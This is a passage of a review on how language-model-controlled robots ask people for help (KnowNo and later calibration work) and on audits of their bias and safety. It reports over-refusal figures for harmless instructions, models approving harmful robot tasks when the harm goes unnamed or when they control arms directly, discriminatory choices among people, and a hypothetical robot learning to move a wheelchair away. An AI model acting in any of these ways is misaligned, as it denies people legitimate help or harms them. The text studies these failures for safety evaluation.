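Suppose the threshold is 0.07 and the model gives these probabilities:

| Option | Probability | Kept |
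|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.60 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.32 | Yes |
| An option not listed here | 0.04 | No |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.03 | No |
| Pick up the plastic bowl | 0.01 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means.

The model always answers with a single letter, so long descriptions don't score lower than short ones. Ren and colleagues also tried scoring whole sentences, in a simulation where a robot arm moved blocks and bowls. With sentence scoring, the robot asked for help in every trial where the instructions were vague about numbers ("a few blocks"), compared with 79% when the model chose a letter. Correcting the sentence scores for length didn't reduce the number of questions.

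### Where the threshold comes from

To set the threshold, people first label a set of example scenarios with the correct option. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took about an hour and a half to label for single decisions. Each scenario gets a score:

score = 1 − probability the model gave to the correct option.

A high score means that the model gave the right answer little probability. Now take a new scenario from the same source. Its score is unknown, but it is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 positions when ranked with the other 400. The chance that it is no higher than the kth smallest labelled score is therefore at least k/401. For an error target of 15%, this has to be at least 0.85:

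k ≥ 0.85 × 401 = 340.85, so k = 341.

If q is the 341st smallest score, the correct option has a probability of at least 1 − q in at least 85% of new scenarios. KnowNo therefore keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. In the bowl example, q would be 0.93.

The 85% is an average over all the sets of 400 scenarios that people might have labelled. Some sets give a threshold that is too high, and about one in 100 would give a success rate below 81%. Ren and colleagues therefore used a stricter rule that reaches the target for 99% of possible sets. With 400 scenarios and a 15% error target, the stricter rule takes about the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st.

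### Poor confidence costs questions

This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are uncalibrated, as long as the model rates new scenarios in the same way as the labelled ones. Suppose it gives each of the five options a probability of 0.2 in every scenario. Every score is then 0.8, the threshold is 0.2, and KnowNo keeps all five options. The set always includes the right answer, but the robot has to ask for help every time.

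Overconfidence has a similar effect. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 in 80 of the 400 scenarios. The 341st smallest score is then 0.99, so KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.01. If the probabilities were accurate, no method could meet the target and keep fewer options on average than KnowNo.

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) measured how often a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, needed help when choosing among six actions in a text version of BabyAI. The target success rate was 95%. Before fine-tuning, the model was confidently wrong so often that it needed help at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 12.7% of steps. A second version, also trained to score wrong actions below the threshold whenever the right action was above it, needed help at 9.7% of steps. Both fine-tuned versions completed 98.7% of missions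 with help. The second completed 49.8% without asking for help at all, compared with 41.2% for the first.

A higher target also led to more questions. The second version asked at 1.0% of steps when the target was 85% and at 13.3% when it was 96%.

### Plans with several steps

A threshold set for single decisions doesn't give an 85% success rate for a whole task, because errors accumulate over the steps. The argument for single decisions also doesn't apply to a sequence of steps, because each action changes what the robot sees next and so the steps depend on one another.

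Ren and colleagues treat a whole task as one labelled example and score it by the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct option at any step. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.35 and 0.7, the score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. They then calculate q from these scores as before. If the correct option's lowest probability in a new task is at least 1 − q, the correct option stays on the list at every step, so the 85% applies to the whole task. However, the threshold is lower because the hardest step sets the score, so the robot asks more questions at the easy steps.

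### Results on two robots

In the first test on a real robot, an arm sorted toy food onto two plates according to a person's tastes. The language model had information about only some of those tastes, so the robot had to ask some questions. The test had 50 trials and a target success rate of 75%. In the second test, a mobile robot in an office kitchen carried out single requests, many of them unclear or unsafe, with a target of 85%.

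Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with Simple Set, an uncalibrated rule that adds options from most to least probable until their total probability passes a chosen level. They adjusted that level until both methods produced the same share of correct plans.

| Method | Sorting: correct plans | Sorting: steps with help | Sorting: trials with help | Kitchen: correct plans | Kitchen: trials with help |
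|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 58% | 92% | 87% | 67% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% | 87% | 81% |
| No help | 41% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 0% |

Help from a person made a large difference, and the robot asked for it less often with conformal prediction than with Simple Set, the uncalibrated rule. Simple Set needed a level of 58% to get 76% of plans correct in the sorting task. With the level set to the actual target of 75%, the robot asked for help at 87% of steps. A user of Simple Set would therefore have to find the right level by trial and error.

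With KnowNo, the sorting robot still completed only 8% of trials without asking a question, so much of the improvement over acting alone came from the person's knowledge.

### Bias towards answer letters

In the multiple-choice format, a language model can favor certain letters regardless of the options they label. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model, PaLM 2, with GPT-3.5, the new model favored D and E and avoided A and B. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of trials instead of 67%. Because the program shuffles the options, the right answer often lands under A or B and gets a low probability. This also happens in the labelled scenarios used to set the threshold, so the threshold falls and the robot asks more questions instead of making more errors.

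That protection lasts only while the format stays the same. If an engineer set the threshold with shuffled options and later always put "an option not listed here" first, the probabilities could change and the guarantee would no longer apply.

Pathak and Krishna (2026) show in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* that the order of the options can affect whether a model declines to answer. They gave open vision-language models images of a simulated robot's failed attempts and a list of possible causes that included "cannot be determined". When that option was last, Qwen2.5-VL chose it for all the failed grasps and for 78% of the cases where the robot hadn't found its target. When it was first, Qwen chose it for only 3% to 6% of the failed grasps and never for the targets not found. Qwen instead chose the second option for 33 of 35 failed grasps. The same change took another model, Cosmos-Reason2,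 from 94% to 3% for targets not found, although it kept refusing to diagnose failed grasps in any order. A refusal may therefore result from the order of the options, and a designer should test several orders before treating it as a sign of doubt.

### Failures hidden in the average

KnowNo's success target applies to all scenarios together, not to each kind separately. If 30% of instructions were ambiguous and all the errors fell on them, half of the ambiguous instructions could fail while the robot still met its 85% target. In one kitchen trial, the robot was told to "Put the soda in the drawer" when there were two sodas and two drawers. KnowNo kept only the option of putting the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot didn't ask. This happened to be what the person wanted. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers.

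The target also does not apply separately to the actions that the robot takes without asking. In the kitchen, the robot asked no question in 33% of trials, and 13% of all plans were wrong. If all the wrong plans came from trials without a question, 39% of the robot's unaided choices would have been wrong. This matters for oversight because a person can stop the robot when the right option is missing from a longer list, but nobody reviews a single wrong option before the robot acts on it.

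Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, tested whether robots ask for help at the right moments. They wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, with one clear and one ambiguous task in each pair. A robot should ask which mug to use if there is a glass one and a ceramic one, but not whether to wash vegetables for a salad. On KnowNo's own kitchen tasks, with GPT-3.5, their results were similar to Ren and colleagues', with 79% success and help in 80% of trials. On the new tasks, KnowNo and two related methods usually either always asked for help or never did. The options these methods kept overlapped with the real alternatives by less than 20% on average.

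The four main models in that test, including GPT-4, were already old, and newer ones may do better. The result is also consistent with the guarantee, which covers how often the right option stays on the list, not whether the robot is unsure when a person would be. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) report in *Introspective Planning* that having the language model reason about its uncertainty before conformal prediction preserves the guarantee and avoids some needless questions.

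### New surroundings, missed objects and failed grasps

The ranking argument assumes that new scenarios come from the same source as the labelled ones. Ren and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by drawing both from the same lists of objects and instructions. The assumption may not hold when a robot moves to another home. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) adds that robot data break the assumption because each decision affects the next, surroundings change, and the robot only occasionally receives the correct answer from an expert. It extends a version of conformal prediction that keeps updating during use, so that it can work with occasional answers.

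A moderate change of setting after the threshold is chosen may do little harm. Wang and colleagues set their threshold in rooms with keys, balls and boxes, then tested 80 missions on a miniature street with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. The model with ordinary fine-tuning completed 95.1% of missions, just above its 95% target, and the other version completed 98.1%. But the first model had completed 98.7% in the familiar rooms, so it lost nearly all of its margin on the street. The street missions were also of the same four types as those in the rooms. A larger change could push the success rate below the target without any warning.

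KnowNo also assumes that the text description of the scene is correct. In the sorting task, the object detector often confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so Ren and colleagues avoided putting them on the table together. In ordinary use, the language model would get the wrong name when the detector made such a mistake, and it might be confident about the wrong object. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) notes more generally that robots can't ask for help with errors they don't detect.

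Sometimes another of the robot's sensors has the missing information. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, a simple classifier using force measurements correctly identified why a grasp had failed 99% of the time, while no classifier using images got above 55%. Given only images, none of the six vision-language models beat the 40% they would have scored by always naming the most common cause. Given ten lines of text summarizing the forces instead, four of them scored between 46% and 54%. A robot could therefore check its other sensors before interrupting a person, if its model can use the readings.

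The third assumption is that the robot can carry out the chosen step. In the kitchen, it managed this about 86% of the time, so 87% correct plans became 76% completed tasks, below the 85% target. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, include the robot's ability in the calibration. Their method takes ten possible movements from the robot's policy, predicts the result of each with a world model and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then rates these descriptions and a further option, "none of the above". What the robot does depends on which options pass the threshold:

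- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks the person what they want.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to guide the arm by remote control, and later learns from the correction.

In tests with a real arm, asking questions raised the robot's success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points, or three trials in 20. When the robot had to put a cup in one of two bins, a person gave input on 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when the person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked the person to take over whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. The new guarantee holds only if the descriptions match what the movements would do. The researchers also have to recalibrate after the robot learns from corrections, because its movements are no longer like those in the labelled examples.

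### When the person is wrong

Ren and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly, but in practice the answer can be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes one such case. On January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. It asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while students were boarding. Nobody was hit. The investigators had not yet determined why the answer was wrong.

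How much harm such errors do depends on how people use the options. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares an expert, who is right whenever the correct option is on the list, with a guesser, who picks from the list at random. Somebody in between gets little help from the list, because it doesn't show which options are more credible, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains.

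KnowNo's kitchen results give a sense of scale. Suppose the right option was on the list equally often whether or not the robot asked, and the person picks it with probability a. The share of correct plans is then

0.87 × (0.33 + 0.67a).

| The person's accuracy | Correct plans |
|---|---|
| 100% | 87% |
| 95% | 84% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 33% (guessing among three) | 48% |

Guessing among three options is a reasonable model of an inattentive person, because the list averaged 2.8 options when the robot asked, although some requests had more than one acceptable option. If the person chose correctly less than about 57% of the time, the robot would do better acting alone, where 62% of its plans were correct.

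Pathak and Krishna simulated human error with a scripted helper that named the true cause of a failure 80% of the time, gave an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and named a wrong cause 5% of the time. The four models with results for this test identified the cause in 70% to 81% of the cases where they asked, close to the helper's own accuracy. But the helper's replies used the same words as the list of causes. When the helper said the same things in everyday language, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% and Cosmos3-Nano's from 77% to 48%. The other two models' accuracy hardly changed.

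Questions also take up people's time, which KnowNo doesn't weigh against the cost of a mistake. Pathak and Krishna do. In their example, a correct repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 11 including the second attempt, and a question costs 3. A robot whose own diagnosis is right with probability p expects to pay 11 − 10p if it acts. If it asks the scripted helper, it expects to pay

3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p.

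Asking is the better choice when p is below 0.59, but it is never worthwhile if a question costs 10. The models' behavior did not reflect this difference. When the stated cost of a question rose from 1 to 10, three of the six still asked every time, and Llama 3.2 asked in only 19% to 29% of cases even at a cost of 1.

None of these robot experiments measured fatigue. Ren and colleagues assumed faithful answers, and Pathak and Krishna's helper was a program. People who answer a robot's questions all day may start to approve whichever option comes first, and the sorting robot asked for help in 92% of its trials. A designer could check for this by occasionally including a question with a known answer. If the person is right 95% of the time, getting 85% of plans correct requires the right option to be on the list in 88% to 90% of cases, depending on how often the robot asks. But raising that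 percentage makes the robot ask more often, so the adjustment works only if the person stays as accurate when answering more questions.

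## Audits of bias in what models call acceptable and feasible for robots

KnowNo asks a person only when its language model gives no single option a clear lead, so the robot may carry out a harmful step without asking if the model is confident about it. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a robot's choices depend on who the people around it are, and whether language models approve harmful tasks. The results below are from the first version, released in June 2024. A revised version appeared in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in 2025.

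### The same task with different people

The first part scores a fixed list of options, as SayCan does. One prompt describes a rescue robot that gives people a low, medium or high priority, and ends with "The rescue priority of … is". Hundt and colleagues filled the blank with descriptions of gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability or age, changed nothing else, and calculated the probability of each option. They assumed that the robot could carry out every option equally well, so only the language score counted. The models were GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small open model.

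For tasks that required a choice between two people, the researchers listed the people in both orders and averaged the results, because a model may favor an option because of its position, as KnowNo's models favored certain answer letters. The table shows the average probability of choosing a nondisabled person minus that of choosing a disabled person.

| Decision | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
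| Whom to ask to carry a heavy box | +0.98 | −0.33 |
| Whom to ask to cook dinner | +0.67 | −0.35 |
| Whom to ask to serve coffee | +0.27 | −0.48 |
| Which hotel guest to help with luggage | −0.97 | −0.28 |

GPT-3.5 tended to assign work to nondisabled people over disabled people, even when the disability was irrelevant to the task. Mistral 7B tended to favor disabled people, so replacing one model with the other would have reversed the robot's bias.

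Mistral 7B also gave Muslim, Palestinian and Middle Eastern people at least a 0.7 probability of being a high security risk, and rated European and Japanese people among the least risky. Both models mostly gave low rescue priority to socially dominant groups, such as white or able-bodied people. GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty room when the prompt used a name for Romani people that many of them consider a slur, but not when it used "Romani".

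Hundt and colleagues also measured how evenly the harmful outputs were spread across groups, with 100% meaning perfectly even. GPT-3.5 scored 20% or less in several cases, while Mistral 7B never scored below 61%. This measure can exaggerate a bias because it ignores how likely the harmful output is. Suppose a model gives one group a 1% chance of being high risk and nine others 0.01% each. The first group then accounts for 92% of the total, although a robot that takes the most probable answer would treat all ten groups alike. The same effect probably explains GPT-3.5's low score for security risk across disabilities, since it gave every group a probability close to zero.

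### Harm without its name

The second part tested four chatbots available in December 2023. The prompt described a robot that could see, speak and move objects. Each chatbot rated the difficulty of 31 harmful tasks and a set of ordinary chores on a five-step scale from "feasible and easy" to "conceptually impossible". In a second version of the prompt, the chatbots also rated each task as acceptable or unacceptable. Four of the harmful tasks, such as picking out criminals by their appearance, were impossible to do properly.

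| Number of failures | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Copilot (GPT-4) | Gemini | HuggingChat (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful task rated acceptable | 8 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmful task rated feasible | 17 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| Impossible task rated feasible, both prompts | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The most important finding for feasibility estimates is that the chatbots were much more likely to accept a harmful task when the prompt described the actions without naming the harm. For example, all four rejected a task that named a sexual offense, but two accepted a description of such an offense. All four accepted taking mobility aids from their users without permission, which the prompt described as moving objects.

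Descriptions of a robot's actions usually don't name the harm an action could do. SayCan's skills have descriptions such as "pick up the sponge", and a planner's subgoals are equally plain. A list of skills may contain "pick up the wallet", but it won't contain "steal". A test that uses only the names of crimes would therefore provide little evidence of how a model rates the steps a robot actually considers.

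Counting "feasible" as a failure is more debatable. A robot with arms may well be able to move a wheelchair, so "feasible" can be correct even when the act is wrong. Hundt and colleagues argue that a system should block harmful tasks by any available means, including rating them impossible, and the chatbots did rate some harmful tasks as harder than ordinary chores. But an agent that plans with feasibility estimates needs them to be accurate. Asking about acceptability separately is safer, and it also reduced errors in the audit. About a fifth of all ratings were wrong when the prompt asked only about difficulty, compared with about an eighth when it also asked about acceptability. These shares are rough because each chatbot answered each version only once.

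### From a biased rating to a learned policy

The audit did not train a reinforcement learning agent. What follows is reasoning from the formulas for priors and rewards, with an invented example.

A robot delivers parcels in an apartment building. Residents A and B are waiting at equal distances, and the robot's description of the scene includes their nationalities. A language model supplies an action prior that gives 0.8 to serving A first and 0.2 to serving B first. Each completed delivery earns the same reward, so the two choices have equal Q-values. Equal Q-values cancel out in the formula that combines them with the prior, so the robot serves A first 80% of the time, whatever the weight α on the prior. More experience doesn't change this, because the robot's value estimates are already correct and the reward doesn't include B's longer waits. This differs from a misspecified prior about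 where the cup is, because there the reward shows that the prior was wrong.

If the language model supplies the reward instead, experience strengthens the bias. If it scores serving A first at 0.9 and serving B first at 0.6, a robot with no prior preference and α = 0.1 learns to serve A first 95% of the time. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value would serve A first every time.

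Failing to name a harm can have the same effect. Suppose B's wheelchair stands in the corridor, and the language model rates "move the chair into the storeroom" as acceptable and feasible. Moving it lets the robot deliver a parcel in three actions instead of the five needed to go around. With a reward of 1 on the final action and γ = 0.9, moving the chair is worth 0.81 and going around 0.66, so the robot learns to take the wheelchair away. A penalty of 0.5 on the first action, for moving a resident's belongings, would lower the 0.81 to 0.31, and the robot would learn to go around. However, somebody has to think of that penalty, and the robot has to recognize whose chair it is.

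### Social bias and task bias

The preference for resident A is a social bias because it depends on who the person is. A language model can also have a task bias, such as a preference for familiar actions, places or objects regardless of who is involved. KnowNo's choice of the top drawer is one example.

Some reinforcement learning experiments have shown effects of task bias, such as the pickaxe missing from ELLM's goals and the needless door checks in MIRA. Such biases usually lower the agent's reward, so a designer can see them in the score, and the agent can often unlearn them if it tries alternatives. *RoboView-Bias* (2025) addresses a related problem, the visual biases that robots may inherit from the vision-language models that control them.

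The evidence on social bias is less direct because Hundt and colleagues, like the later fairness audits described below, tested a language model's decisions, not a policy that had learned from them. The drawer experiment in *CriticHack* supports the idea that training can amplify an error in the reward, but that error did not involve unequal treatment of people.

### Whether newer models do better

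In a simulated hospital room, newer models were generally better at refusing harmful instructions. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models 270 such instructions, and the models responded by choosing from 11 robot skills. Another language model judged whether each response violated medical ethics. On average, 54.4% did. The correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61. The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open ones.

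Refusals still depended on wording. The models refused plausible-sounding instructions, such as changing the settings of a medical device, less often than openly destructive ones. One of the nine categories covered discriminatory care, but its instructions told the robot to discriminate, so they tested obedience rather than whether a model would treat patients unequally on its own.

The improvement is less reassuring when a model controls the robot's movements directly. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on five dangerous tasks. Most of the tasks sounded harmless. One was to put a can on a burner, but the can held compressed air.

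| What the model does | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Gives a user instructions in text | 73% |
| Writes a plan in text as the robot's controller | 84% |
| Writes a program for the simulated robot | 25% |
| Moves the simulated gripper, using camera images | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects | 18% |

Giving the models a list of objects made no difference, so failure to recognize the objects can't be the main explanation. On a physical robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials in which they controlled the gripper's position. In the 174 trials where a model complied with the burner task, its output never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models gave these reasons for refusing in text. Sun and colleagues tested only five tasks, with one wording for each, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the gap is large, and it counts against any audit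 that only asks a model in text what a robot should do, including Hundt and colleagues'.

Social bias also persists in some later models. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, wrote 3,157 descriptions of a pedestrian about to cross a road, then added personal characteristics and changed nothing else. Qwen-3 8B decided to stop for 92% of pedestrians when the text gave no gender, but for only 61% when it called the pedestrian female. It stopped for about 10% of those described as paralyzed. Perhaps it treated paralysis as ruling out crossing, but driving on would still be dangerous.

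GPT-4o nearly always stopped. With thousands of scenarios, some of its differences between religions were statistically significant even though they were only about half a percentage point. Mistral 7B also stopped far more consistently than Qwen-3, a newer model of similar size, so newer models are not necessarily less socially biased. These models are now old, and the study does not show how the current generation would behave.

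*Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot errand that closely resembles the parcel example. A simulated robot had to take a document about staff leave to one of two equally distant human-resources officers. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1 consistently sent it to Mary, 55 and American, instead of Tom, 25 and Asian. Name, age and origin all differed, so the test can't show which of them mattered. Mary was also listed second, but position alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the choices became more even when the researchers randomly altered the personal details.

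### Testing before deployment

Hundt and colleagues propose treating a robot system as unsafe after a single failure, much as engineers would ground an aircraft if a critical part failed in an early test. The developers would then have to find the cause, fix it and test again, though passing would not prove the system safe. Hundt and colleagues also suggest limiting robots to settings in which they have passed tests, and filtering irrelevant personal details out of requests. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) also calls for independent certification, as in aviation and medicine, and warns that language models should not be a robot's only controller.

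The single-failure rule is clear, but it doesn't distinguish Copilot, which accepted one harmful task, from HuggingChat, which accepted ten. It also depends on the testers' judgement of what is harmful. Hundt and colleagues acknowledge that handing someone a photograph and asking for money could be blackmail in an office but an ordinary sale in a gallery. A model could also pass by refusing nearly everything. To check for this, Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each harmful instruction as a harmless one. The models refused 11.9% of the harmless versions on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%.

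Removing personal details can also lead a robot to treat users badly, because it won't know, for example, that a user is blind and may need a different kind of help. Liu and colleagues' random alterations have the same drawback. Personal details can still slip in unnoticed. When Yoldas and colleagues used a vision-language model to describe street scenes, it mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being asked.

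In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) tested whom four models would help first in four countries and compared the answers with a survey of whom people would spare in a car crash. The models matched differences between countries poorly, especially in Chinese and Japanese, and prompts that only told them to reason could make this worse. Ng and Kasneci propose making such tests a condition of deployment, but they call the survey a descriptive baseline and want legal rights to apply as well. Preferences about fatal crashes may not carry over to a robot tutor, and a popular preference can be unfair.

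In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only the faces in photographs and found that the measured bias varied substantially with the question format (forced choice, multiple choice or salary recommendation). An audit that uses only one format could therefore miss a bias. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent audits concentrate on high-stakes decisions such as hiring. It instead samples everyday activities, which are closer to what a household robot does.

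Training can strengthen a small bias in the reward, so testing the language model alone isn't enough for a learning agent. A designer could also swap the descriptions of residents A and B in the trained policy's input and compare whom the robot serves first and how long each resident waits. The waiting times would reveal the bias even though the robot's reward does not include them.
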